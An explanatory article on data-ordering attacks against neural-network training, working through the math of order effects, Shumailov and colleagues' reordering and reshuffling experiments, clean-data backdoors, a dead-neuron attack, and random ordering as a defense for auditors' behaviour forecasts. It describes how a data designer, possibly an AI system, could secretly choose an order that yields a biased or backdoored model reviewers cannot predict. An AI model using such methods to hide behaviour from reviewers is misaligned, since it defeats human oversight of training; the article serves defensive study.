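# Data-ordering attacks on model training, and random training order as a defense

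## What is a data-ordering attack, and what does it have to do with forecasting?

A data-ordering attack influences how a machine-learning model turns out by changing the order in which the training program uses its examples, or how it groups them, without altering the examples themselves. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) described such attacks and presented them as new. Earlier work on corrupted training had mostly dealt with people who add bad examples to a dataset or alter good ones. In the paper's example of that older method, someone adds a red pixel above every tank in a collection of photographs, so that the trained model also labels other things under a red pixel as tanks. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone inspecting the photographs might notice the red pixels,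 but inspection would not reveal an attack that changed only the order of the photographs.

Data order can also make forecasting harder when there is no attacker. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave before paying for the training run can ask a reviewer to read the training data and make a prediction. If the model's behavior also depends on the order of the data, the reviewer can't reliably predict it from the data alone, and whoever arranged the data may know something the reviewer doesn't. One possible remedy is to choose the order at random, in a way that person can't control. Whether this helps depends on how the order affects training.

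### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, and gives an output, such as a credit score. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. The loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The training program uses the gradient to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

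A toy model might have a single parameter, w, and multiply its input by w. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The model outputs 2, so the squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient at that point is −16, so the loss falls as w rises. At a learning rate of 0.05, the program raises w by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6, and the loss has dropped to 5.76. In a real network, the program adjusts millions or billions of parameters at once in this way.

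Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every small step would cost too much, so the program uses a batch, a group of examples whose average loss drives one update. In symbols:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

Here θₖ stands for all the parameters before the update, Lₖ for the average loss on the current batch, ∇ for the gradient and η for the learning rate. The program computes each gradient at the parameters produced by the earlier batches, so the order of the batches affects the gradients.

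An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 1,563 updates with 32 images per batch. Shumailov and colleagues trained on it for 100 epochs, or roughly 156,000 updates, which is a small run by today's standards.

Training programs normally shuffle the examples before each epoch and then cut the shuffled list into batches. The method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because "stochastic" means random. When every batch is equally likely to come next, the expected value of the batch gradient equals the gradient over the whole dataset, but any single batch can be far off. A batch of thirty-two loan applicants may happen to include twenty defaulters, and the update after it will make the model overestimate everyone's risk of default. Training still works because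 such chance errors mostly cancel out over thousands of updates. This relies on the order being random, which, as Shumailov and colleagues observe, practitioners rarely test or enforce.

A computer usually shuffles the training data with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that computes a random-looking stream of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same shuffle every time. Developers like this because it lets them repeat a run exactly or almost exactly, and they often use the same seed to set the parameters' starting values. But anyone who knows the seed and the program can also work out the whole order in advance.

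The last item is the hyperparameters, the settings that people choose and training does not adjust. They include the learning rate and its schedule (how the rate rises and falls during the run), the batch size, and the number of epochs.

### Ten rich men and ten poor women

In April 2021 the same researchers explained their idea on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. They gave the example of a company or country that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system but also wants to be able to claim that it trained the system fairly. It assembles financial data that represent the whole population, then starts the training on ten rich men and ten poor women from that dataset. The "initialisation bias" from these first examples makes the system sexist.

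Among those twenty people, sex predicts wealth perfectly, so the program can quickly lower the loss by tying the score to sex. The first updates can push the parameters in that direction, and every later update starts from there. An auditor who counts the rows of the dataset will still find men and women, rich and poor, in their proper proportions, and the company could truthfully say that it trained on representative data.

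The credit example illustrates what a data-ordering attack is, but it is a thought experiment, not evidence that so slight an attack would work. The post reports no credit model trained this way. Many thousands of examples follow the first twenty, and the link between sex and wealth is much weaker in them, so each later batch pulls the parameters back. Whether the early bias survives must depend on the model, the learning rate and the length of the run. The paper's own experiments used small image and news-article classifiers, and the attacker did much more than choose the first twenty examples, either interfering for at least a whole epoch or feeding in specially assembled batches.

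The credit example also differs from the paper in who the attacker is, which matters for forecasting. Shumailov and colleagues mostly have an intruder in mind. They say his code could sit in the operating system that answers requests for files, the disk, the software that does the random sampling, the manager of a distributed storage system, or the stage that fetches data ahead of time. In a large training run, different parties may control these components. The company in the credit example doesn't need to break in, because it already decides what goes into the training run and when.

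In that position it can be called a data designer, meaning the person or AI system that writes or selects the training data and may also propose its order. A designer who hands over a finished file has to plan the order beforehand, whereas the paper's intruder follows the run and rearranges the data as it goes. But the designer also chooses the data, which the intruder does not.

### What counts as order

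People use "data ordering" loosely for several different abilities an attacker might have. Suppose a dataset has six examples, A to F, and the training program takes them two at a time, first AB, then CD, then EF.

An attacker who can only permute the set has to use each example exactly once per epoch. He can change the order of whole batches, say to EF, AB, CD, which the paper calls batch reordering. Or he can regroup the examples, say into AD, BE, CF, which it calls batch reshuffling, though despite the name the arrangement is deliberate, not random. Swapping A and B inside their own batch has no effect in the plain version of the method, because the program averages over the batch before it updates the parameters. But a thousand batches can still be ordered in 1,000! ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

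An attacker might also repeat some examples and leave others out, as in AA, AB, AC. The paper calls this batch replacement and counts it among its ordering attacks, but it gives the attacker more power than reordering does. The model never trains on D, E or F, so its training data no longer matches the full dataset. With replacement, our credit-scoring company could use the rich men and the poor women over and over and skip everyone else. The result would be ordinary sampling bias, but the company could still point to a respectable dataset. The distinction affects how to read the paper's most striking claim, that an attacker can plant a backdoor with clean data. The abstract describes changing only the order, and the results table labels those runs as reordered natural data. But the experiment appears under the heading of batch replacement, and the method picks natural examples that imitate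 the effect of doctored ones, with no requirement to use each example once.

(The credit example itself could fall on either side. If the twenty people come first and never return within the epoch, the company has merely permuted its data. If the program goes over them many times before it touches the rest, the company has done more than that. The blog post leaves this open.)

Another power is deciding which kind of data comes at which stage of training. Developers of large language models usually train in stages, with a long run on general text followed by shorter runs on selected material or example conversations. A deliberate order or timing like this is called a curriculum. Most curricula have no malicious purpose, and might put easy examples first or the best data last. Shumailov and colleagues took their ordering policies from research on curricula, but used them to prevent a model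 from generalising rather than to help it. A curriculum that used each example once and changed no other setting would simply be a permutation of the data. In practice, each stage tends to have its own learning rate and number of passes, and sometimes a different loss. Moving a thousand documents from the first stage to the last therefore changes how strongly each one affects the parameters, as well as when.

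Of the designer's three powers, only permuting a fixed set is purely a matter of order. If a defender takes that power away, the designer may still have the other two.

### The forecasting problem

A behaviour forecast is a prediction, made from the training data before the run, of how the trained model will behave. The reviewer who makes it might work by careful reading, by small trial runs or by statistics. In each case the object of the forecast is a model that depends on more than the data. Write the trained model as

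θ = T(D, π, s, h)

where T is the training procedure, D the set of examples, π their order and their grouping into batches, s the seed, and h the hyperparameters. With all four fixed, the result is fixed as well, apart from small rounding differences that parallel hardware can introduce. In an ordinary run the program computes π from s by shuffling. It is still worth writing them separately, because a designer may deliver the data in a set order and leave only the starting parameters to the seed.

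The powers from the credit example differ in what they change. Permuting the data changes only π. Batch replacement in effect swaps D for another dataset while the reviewer still reads the original. Restaging usually changes both π and h.

A reviewer who gets only D has one of the four inputs, while a designer who proposes the order, supplies the training script with a seed in it and recommends a learning rate has set all four. That designer may now be an AI system. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the AI company Anthropic increasingly uses its model Claude to generate and process training data, according to an amended filing for its 2026 stock-market listing. In September 2026, Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up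 from less than 1 percent in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Both claims are self-reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a newer account from an outside evaluator, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

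Showing the reviewer the other three inputs would help with the hyperparameters, which are few and fairly easy to understand, but the order is much harder to interpret. To predict its effect, the reviewer would have to follow the combined effect of perhaps hundreds of thousands of updates, each of which depends on all those before it. The only dependable way to do that is to run the training, which is no longer forecasting. Testing the finished model is still worthwhile, but testers find what they think to look for, and a backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger.

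In practice, a reviewer is likely to use an order-blind forecast, one that gives the same answer for every order of the same data. If two orders produce models that behave differently, an order-blind forecast of a definite behaviour must be wrong about at least one of them. The forecast may still be useful if the behaviour hardly varies with the order. The reviewer can also give odds instead of a definite answer, but the reliability of those odds depends heavily on who picked the order.

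Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in a thousand orderings of the training data yields a credit model biased against women and the rest yield a fair one. If the order is chosen at random, a reviewer who forecasts a 99.9 percent chance of a fair model is right. But suppose the designer can privately try several thousand orders, keeping the settings and the seed for the starting parameters the same, and then submit one that produces a biased model. The reviewer sees the same data and still forecasts a 99.9 percent chance of a fair model, even though the model will be biased.

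## Why does the order of harmless examples change the trained model?

Order matters because a batch's gradient changes as the parameters change. If each batch had the same gradient at all parameter values, reordering the batches would only reorder the same steps, and training would end with the same parameters.

### Two updates

Take two batches, A and B, and write g_A and g_B for their gradients at the starting parameters θ. A step on A moves the parameters to

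θ′ = θ − η g_A

The program now computes B's gradient at θ′, not at θ. To work out how much that changes it, we need the Hessian, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. With one parameter, the Hessian is a single number, the curvature of the loss. It is large in a narrow valley and zero on a straight slope. With many parameters it is a square table with a row and a column for each parameter, and each entry gives the change in one parameter's gradient when another parameter goes up a little. Multiplying B's Hessian, H_B, by the step just taken gives the approximate change in B's gradient:

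gradient of B at θ′ ≈ g_B − η H_B g_A

So B's gradient has shifted by minus the learning rate times B's Hessian times A's gradient. The step on B multiplies all of this by −η, and the two possible orders end at

A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B

The results of the two orders differ only in the last term. The difference is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), plus a remainder of order η³. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a bound on this remainder when the losses are smooth. Neither batch needs to contain anything unusual, because the difference comes from combining one batch's gradient with the other's curvature.

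The preprint *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) checked the formula on small image classifiers. At learning rates up to 0.01, the measured gap was 99 to 100 percent of the predicted one. This test covered two small steps, and real training takes many more. Sweeney tested how long the formula stays useful on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, adjusting only 1 or 2 percent of its parameters. Sweeney used the formula once, at the start, to predict which order of two text sources would leave the model with the lower loss on a third. The prediction was right in 93.0 percent of 1,020 trials when the model took one step on each source, in 81.5 percent at 20 steps each, and in 65.3 percent at 50. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

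Fifty steps is a tiny fraction of a full run, which has hundreds of thousands. Someone planning the order of examples for a long run can't rely on a single calculation at the start. They would have to recalculate during training, which an intruder inside the training system could do, or rehearse the run on another model.

### A whole epoch

Shumailov and colleagues base their attack on the same calculation, extended to a whole epoch of N batches. They take it from Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. With every gradient g and Hessian H measured at the starting parameters θ₁, the epoch ends at

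θ₁ − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Hⱼ gₖ + a remainder of order N³η³

The first sum runs over all the batches, so it is the same in any order. The second runs over every pair in which batch k comes before batch j, and this is the part that depends on the sequence. Swapping two neighbouring batches changes one pair, and reversing the epoch changes all of them. An epoch of 1,563 batches has about 1.2 million pairs. (The term does not average to zero over random orders, but its average is the same whoever draws them.)

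An attacker wants to make this second sum large in a harmful direction. In an appendix, Shumailov and colleagues work through a one-dimensional case in which the attacker sorts the gradients from highest to lowest. Sorting is guaranteed to increase the sum's expected value if the gradients vary enough relative to their average and the curvature varies little. Shumailov and colleagues also use this result to explain why reordering whole batches does less damage than regrouping the examples. Averaging within a batch evens out its examples, which leaves less variation between batches to exploit. In the actual attacks, they sort by loss because calculating the sum would take a lot of computation and examples with large errors tend to have large gradients.

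However, the expansion is accurate only when the learning rate times the number of batches, Nη, is small, because the remainder grows with the cube of Nη. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. For 1,563 batches at a learning rate of 0.1, Nη is about 156. The expansion shows where order enters the calculation, but it is unsuitable for estimating how much damage an attack on such a run would do.

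### One parameter and two kinds of example

A case small enough to solve exactly avoids this problem. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, starting at 0. Examples of type A pull w towards +1, with loss ½(w − 1)², and examples of type B pull it towards −1, with loss ½(w + 1)². Both losses have curvature 1, and each batch contains one example. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves w a tenth of the way to +1 if the example is type A, or to −1 if it is type B.

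A step on A takes w from 0 to 0.1. B's target is now 1.1 away instead of 1, so the step on B lowers w by 0.11, to −0.01. If B comes first, w ends at +0.01. The two-step formula gives exactly this gap, 0.1² × (−1 − 1) = −0.02.

Longer sequences can end much further apart.

| Order | Final w at learning rate 0.1 | Final w at learning rate 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | −0.01 | −0.000001 |
| B, A | +0.01 | +0.000001 |
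| 100 A, then 100 B | −1.00 | −0.009 |
| A, B, A, B and so on, 100 of each | −0.05 | −0.00009 |
| 100 of each, shuffled | mean 0, standard deviation 0.22 | mean 0, standard deviation 0.0007 |

Order matters because each training step shrinks the contribution of the examples before it. With a learning rate of η, an example followed by m more steps adds its target times η(1 − η)ᵐ to the final value of w. When η is 0.1, the last ten examples out of 200 carry 65 percent of the total weight, while the first carries less than a ten-billionth. By this arithmetic, the company that wanted a sexist credit model would have biased it more by putting the rich men and poor women last instead of first.

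At a learning rate of 0.001, the first of the 200 examples still has 82 percent as much weight as the last, so the As and Bs nearly cancel in any order. But a small learning rate only delays the effect, which depends on the learning rate multiplied by the length of the block. With 10,000 As followed by 10,000 Bs, w ends within 0.0001 of −1 even at 0.001.

Blocks of similar data matter because their effects add up. At the lower learning rate, the blocked order ends about twelve times as far from zero as a typical shuffle does. In the preprint *The Order Is The Message*, independent researcher LeDoux (2026) describes how, in general, order effects that point the same way grow in proportion to the number of steps, while those that point in random directions grow only with the square root of that number.

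The example also shows why grouping matters. If each batch contained one A and one B, the two pulls would cancel and w would stay at 0. Rearranging those batches would have no effect, but someone who could regroup the examples into batches of only As or only Bs could bring w close to either −1 or +1.

(For 100 As followed by 100 Bs, the epoch expansion gives −0.01 at the lower learning rate, which is close. At the higher one it gives −100, and w can't go below −1.)

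A neural network can lose what it learned earlier when its training data change abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kwapong trained small networks to distinguish one pair of handwritten digits, then another. When both tasks used the same two outputs, accuracy on the first pair fell by 35 percentage points on average. In one run it fell from 99 percent to about 16 percent, and the network learned the new pair within tens of steps. When each pair had its own outputs, the average drop was 1.3 points. The amount of forgetting almost exactly matched the difference in loss between the two training orders, but Kwapong notes that this is nearly true by construction, because a network ends up near its best on the task it learns last.

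So a change of block does the most harm when the new data train the same outputs toward different targets. The theoretical analysis in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (2023) supports this, since its order term is likely to be large when a change in the data creates a sharp contrast between the gradients.

Order can change the trained model even when the loss function is simpler than a neural network's. LeDoux writes that with a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, order is irrelevant to the final solution. That holds if the steps shrink towards zero slowly enough, but not if they stay the same size. Our one-parameter model has a convex loss, and the blocked order leaves it at −1 when the best compromise is 0. Shumailov and colleagues found something similar when they fitted a straight line, a model with two parameters and one best solution, to points scattered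 around y = 2x + 17. When they ordered the data by error, the parameters circled the solution without reaching it, and a tenfold larger step size made the swings much wider.

### When there is more than one solution

The loss of a neural network usually has many valleys, and the order of examples might affect which one training reaches. Models in different valleys can have equally low loss on the training data and still behave differently on new inputs. A bowl-shaped loss can't illustrate this effect of order because it has only one solution.

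A third type of example, C, with loss ¼(w² − 1)², shows how order can determine which valley training ends in. This loss is zero at w = −1 and w = +1, with a ridge between them at w = 0. Suppose training starts at 0 again with a learning rate of 0.1, and uses one A, one B and then a hundred Cs. After the first two steps, w is −0.01, slightly to the left of the ridge, and the Cs move it to −1. If B comes before A, w is +0.01 after two steps and ends at +1.

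Swapping two of the 102 examples has turned a gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2. The curvature on the ridge is negative, so the gap grows by about 10 percent per step until the two runs settle in separate valleys. In a bowl, where the curvature is positive, later steps shrink any gap between two runs. The total loss over all 102 examples is the same in both valleys, so a developer who watched only the training loss could not tell which order the program had used.

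The credit company's plan could work in a case like this. The model would have to be near a ridge when it trained on the first twenty applicants, and no later training could push it back across. The example cannot show whether a real credit model would start near such a ridge.

Once w has settled at −1, a single A moves it to −0.8, and if more Cs follow, they bring it back. If training stops right after the A, w stays at −0.8. So order can matter early in training, before the model has settled on a solution, and near the end, when little training is left to undo a change. A long enough block of As can still change the solution even after w has settled. Six in a row leave w at −0.06, still left of the ridge, while seven take it across to +0.04.

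LeDoux argues that the order of examples has the most influence on a feature while the model is still forming it, and calls this the feature's critical learning period. In a large network, different features may form at different times, and an auditor who checks only the start of the run could then miss critical periods that come later. LeDoux's experiment followed a small network learning a single arithmetic task, so the idea that a large model has many such periods remains a conjecture.

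Some direct evidence suggests that early order effects fade. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, trained each of four language models on two sources of text in both orders and compared the resulting weights. After one step on each source, the two-step formula identified which order had produced which weights in 92 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This signal weakened with further training. However, the test measures the gap between the two sets of weights only in the direction that the formula predicted at the start. The models could still drift apart in other directions, so the weaker signal does not prove that they end up behaving alike.

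### Momentum, Adam and a falling learning rate

All of this assumed plain SGD at a constant learning rate. Developers usually train with optimisers that also use gradients from earlier steps, and lower the learning rate during the run. Both change how much weight an example has at each position.

With momentum, the program doesn't step along the latest gradient but along a running average of recent ones:

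m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then θ ← θ − ηm

A common value of β is 0.9. A gradient then has 10 percent of its effect immediately, 9 percent at the next step, then 8.1 percent, and so on. If the run stops after K steps, the gradient from step r has had a fraction 1 − β^(K−r+1) of its effect, which is nearly all of it for early gradients and a tenth for the last. This can reverse the result of the two-step example. With momentum, A then B ends at about +0.009 instead of −0.01, because the program has applied more of A's pull than of B's.

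This effect is also larger than the one under plain SGD when the learning rate is small, because it is proportional to η rather than η². Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, tested this by restarting training from one saved state with the same data in different orders. Halving the learning rate cut the spread of the results to a quarter under plain SGD, but only to about half under momentum. AdamW, a widely used optimiser related to momentum, gave nearly the same pattern as momentum. When Sweeney adjusted the length of the optimiser's memory to match the learning rate, the spread followed the plain SGD pattern again, which supports the idea that memory causes the effect.

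The calculation covers a short stretch of training and includes only what each gradient has contributed by the end of it. If training continues, later steps apply the rest, so momentum mainly affects the examples just before the run ends. With a hundred As followed by a hundred Bs at a learning rate of 0.1, w still ends within about 0.01 of −1.

Adam combines momentum with a separate adjustment for each parameter. It divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small but steady gradients can still change substantially. AdamW is a version that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. The average that measures gradient size usually covers about the last thousand steps. A batch with unusually large gradients therefore shrinks the steps for later batches but not earlier ones, which is another reason the order of batches affects the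 trained model.

LeDoux also suggests that Adam could amplify a deliberate ordering. If consecutive batches keep pushing a parameter the same way, momentum accumulates the push, and because Adam divides by gradient size, steady gradients produce larger steps than erratic ones. LeDoux leaves to others a full analysis of how these effects combine. Adam also makes the effect of order harder to predict with the plain formula, which Sweeney found was right in only 57.1 percent of trials after 20 AdamW steps per source. That result is evidence against the formula's predictions and doesn't show that order matters less.

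Lowering the learning rate works against recency, because later examples get smaller steps. Let the two steps in our example have learning rates η₁ and η₂. Then A followed by B ends at

η₁ − η₂ − η₁η₂

With equal rates this is −η², as before. If the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05, it is +0.045, so the earlier example has a much larger effect.

The two effects balance exactly if the learning rates are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. Each of the 200 examples then ends up with the same weight, so their order does not matter, at least in this one-parameter bowl. A hundred As followed by a hundred Bs leave w at exactly 0. If the learning rate falls more slowly than this, later examples get more weight, and if it falls faster, earlier ones do.

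Many schedules don't fit neatly into either group. If the learning rate falls in a straight line from 0.1 to zero over the 200 steps, the blocked order ends at about −0.85 instead of −1. The most influential example is then the one about 45 steps before the end, after which the steps become too small to have much effect. A data designer who knows the schedule could calculate this in advance and put a block of data where it would have the most influence.

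When there is more than one solution, a falling learning rate also makes it harder for the model to leave its current valley. At a rate of 0.1, seven As in a row were enough to move w from −1 across the ridge, but at 0.01 it takes 69 in a row.

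## Can reordering alone damage a training run?

Yes, but in the experiments so far, severe damage required an attacker who could regroup the examples into different batches. Changing only the order of randomly drawn batches did much less harm, and most of the harm that Shumailov and colleagues attributed to batch order in 2021 may have had another cause.

### An attacker who can't see the model

Shumailov and colleagues assumed an attacker inside the data pipeline who can hold examples back and release them in a different order. The attacker can't see the model, its errors or its progress, and knows nothing about the dataset when training begins. The researchers also tested an attacker who could compute the target model's loss directly, and found that he did no better at regrouping examples.

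Since the usual attacker can't measure the target's errors, he trains a surrogate model, a separate model of his own, and measures its errors instead. The attack has two stages:

1. During the first epoch, he passes every batch on unchanged, keeps a copy, and trains the surrogate on it.
2. From then on, he computes the surrogate's loss on the data, sorts the examples or batches by that loss, and sends them to the target in an order of his choosing. The surrogate trains on the same batches, which keeps it roughly in step with the target.

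The surrogate can be much weaker than the target. On CIFAR-10, the target was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and the surrogate was LeNet-5, a far smaller design from the 1990s. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes instead of ten, the target was the larger ResNet-50 and the surrogate was MobileNet, a network designed for phones. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, the target was a simple text classifier with three layers on top of averaged word vectors, and the surrogate had one layer. None of the surrogates could learn its dataset as well as the target could, so Shumailov and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

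They tested four ways of arranging the sorted data. With six batches, numbered from the lowest loss to the highest, the policies give these sequences:

| Policy | Order of the batches |
| --- | --- |
| Low to high | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| High to low | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4 |
| Oscillating outward | 3, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6 |

In batch reordering, the attacker sorts whole batches by loss. In batch reshuffling, the attacker sorts individual examples by loss and cuts the sorted list into new batches, so under the low-to-high policy the first batch contains the easiest examples in the dataset and the last contains the hardest. Reordering gives the attacker much less variation to exploit, because with 32 examples per batch, the average loss varies less than a fifth as much between batches as the loss varies between individual examples.

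The version presented at NeurIPS in late 2021 has the same main numbers as the June preprint. In the later version, Shumailov and colleagues concede that the loss may not track gradient size for every model. They also compare batch reordering to anti-curriculum learning, in which a model trains on hard examples first, and link to their code.

### The damage to accuracy

Shumailov and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, 200 on CIFAR-100 and 50 on AGNews. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the range over the four policies.

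| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Batch reordering | 78.2 to 79.7 | 51.5 to 54.0 | 90.4 to 91.8 |
| Batch reshuffling | 26.1 to 31.0 | 18.0 to 31.4 | 56.5 to 89.2 |

Reordering whole batches lowered accuracy by about 11 to 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 on CIFAR-100. It had essentially no effect on AGNews, where the changes ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.9. In the text of the NeurIPS version, Shumailov and colleagues say reordering degrades performance by zero to 15 percent, a range that is too low for their own CIFAR-100 results.

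Reshuffling did far more damage than the table shows. Shumailov and colleagues took each figure from the epoch with the lowest test loss. They say that for the reshuffled runs this was the first epoch, when the attacker was still collecting data and had not yet interfered. The 26 to 31 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore roughly what the model reached before the attack. After that, both image models stayed near random guessing (about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100) for almost the whole run.

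Sorting by loss probably does damage partly because it also sorts by class. If the surrogate currently tends to label everything a cat, it will have a low loss on cats and a high loss on most other pictures, so many of the cats end up together. The target then trains on blocks of similar examples, which makes catastrophic forgetting more likely. The two ResNets have a further weakness because they use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages from the current batch during training and stored averages at test time. If the batches are all unusual in different ways, the stored averages may not suit an ordinary mix of pictures.

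Reshuffling also hurt the text models under three of the four policies. Those three lowered accuracy on AGNews by 25 to 34 points, while the inward policy lowered it by only 1.6. Shumailov and colleagues ran each condition once, and they say results vary between runs by 1 to 3 percent for the image models and up to 15 percent for the text model. The three large drops are well outside that range, but the 1.6-point drop could easily be chance.

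### Stored batches and fresh batches

The four reordering policies did almost the same damage on CIFAR-10, within 1.5 points of one another, although two of them, high-to-low and low-to-high, are exact opposites. That would be surprising if the sequence caused the damage. It seems more likely that most of the damage came from something all four attacks had in common.

In the appendix to the June preprint, Shumailov and colleagues report each attack under two conditions. In one, the attacker stores the batches from the first epoch and replays them in a new arrangement for the rest of the run. In the other, the attacker rearranges data that the training program samples afresh for each epoch. The main results come from the stored-batch condition. On CIFAR-10, batch reordering lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points with stored batches, but by less than 2 points with fresh data. Reshuffling was destructive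 in both conditions.

Replaying stored batches changes more than their order. Image classifiers normally train with data augmentation, which alters each picture slightly every time it comes up, for instance by cropping it differently or flipping it from left to right. The model rarely trains on the same image twice, so it can't just memorise the pictures. The attacker's stored copies already contain the alterations from the first epoch, so every replay repeats them. Over 100 epochs, a model that should have trained on up to 5 million variants of the 50,000 pictures instead trains on the same 50,000 images a hundred times. Each batch also contains the same pictures every time.

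This would produce the pattern in the results, where the reordered models reached 99.4 to 99.6 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 95.5 percent for the normal model, but did much worse on the test data. Models that have memorised their training pictures behave like this, and training without augmentation alone often lowers an image classifier's test accuracy by several points. It could also explain why reordering didn't affect AGNews, since simple text classifiers usually train without augmentation, so the attacker could freeze only the grouping. Replaying the stored batches in random order would separate the effect of freezing from the effect of the sequence.

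Under the definitions used so far, replaying stored batches changes more than the order, because it also withholds training data (the new crops and flips). The fresh-data condition is a better test of order alone. The drop of less than 2 points in that condition is about the same as the normal variation between runs, so this experiment gives no good evidence that reordering random batches harms a model.

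That doesn't prove such an attack is impossible. Sorting by a weak model's loss is a crude method, and an attacker with access to the gradients might do better by calculating the order-dependent term from the previous section. After testing a large set of variations, Shumailov and colleagues concluded that their attacks work as long as the surrogate learns, training doesn't converge straight away, and the learning rate is high enough. For CIFAR-10 they list the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the default, so order may have a larger effect in that experiment than in a typical run.

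For a defender, controlling how examples are grouped into batches matters much more than controlling the order of the batches. If the training program draws random batches and applies fresh alterations every epoch, an attacker who can only reorder those batches has little effect on accuracy, at least with these methods. An attacker who can regroup the examples can ruin the run even when the program supplies fresh data.

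### One bad epoch

Shumailov and colleagues also tested how long the damage from a brief attack lasts. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in random order, let the attacker reorder the data during epoch 10 only, and then returned to random order until epoch 100. They chose epoch 10 arbitrarily. Besides the loss-based policies, they tried sorting the examples by class, so that each batch contained images from only one class.

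Sorting by class did the most harm. It wiped out much of the model's progress, and the effects were still visible at the end of the run, 90 epochs later. Reordering whole batches from low to high loss, a much milder intervention, left the model about 3 percent worse at epoch 100. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because the drop is near the top of the reported range for ordinary variation between runs, and the graph's error bars show only how much accuracy varied between batches. The class-sorted result is more convincing because the model's performance collapsed at the moment of the attack.

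(Shumailov and colleagues describe the degradation as lasting more than 90 epochs, but 90 epochs after the attack is simply where the run stopped. The experiment can't show whether the model would eventually have caught up.)

A model can be expected to forget when it trains on one class at a time, but it is more surprising that so many epochs of normal training failed to repair the damage. The model may have crossed into a different valley, like the one-parameter model that seven identical examples pushed over the ridge, or the bad epoch may have disabled part of the network.

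### Dead neurons

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to cause that second kind of damage. Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If a unit's total is negative for every training example, it always outputs zero and no gradient flows back through it, so training may never revive it. If enough units die this way, the network has less capacity to learn.

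Li and colleagues looked for a short sequence of ordinary examples that would push a network towards this state. Their attacker knows the model and its starting parameters, and he builds the sequence one example at a time:

1. He takes each unused example in a pool of 5,000 and tests what would happen if it came next. For each test, he starts from the same saved model and trains it on the sequence so far plus that example.
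2. He adds up all the weights in one chosen layer of the resulting model. A lower sum should make negative totals more likely.
3. He keeps the example that gives the lowest sum, then repeats the search for the next position.

He then puts the finished sequence in front of the rest of the training data. Every example keeps its content and its label.

Li and colleagues tested this by training a small network for five epochs on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. When the attacker chose the first 100 examples, the final test accuracy was 95.04 percent instead of 95.93, a difference of 89 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The results for shorter sequences were uneven. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below the normal run.

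| Examples chosen by the attacker | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 75 | 1.01 | 1.68 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.63 | 0.89 |

A sequence of 50 examples ended up doing less harm than one of 20, and for three of the four lengths the gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth epoch. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, with the same seed, and did not claim statistical significance. Ordinary shuffles of MNIST might differ from one another by similar amounts. Checking this would require training on several random orders, and ideally also on sequences that begin with 100 randomly chosen examples. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy without counting dead units, so even if the attack caused the drop, it may have done so other than through dead units.

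Still, the design is closer to the forecasting problem than the attack of 2021 was, because Li and colleagues' attacker delivers a fixed list, as a data designer could if he also knew the starting parameters. The search is expensive for such a small effect. Even if he saves the model after each choice so as not to repeat work, selecting 100 examples takes about 495,000 trial updates, while the five epochs of training use only 300,000 examples in total. (The study's larger losses came from adding synthetic images to the dataset, which is a different kind of attack.)

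### Would anyone notice?

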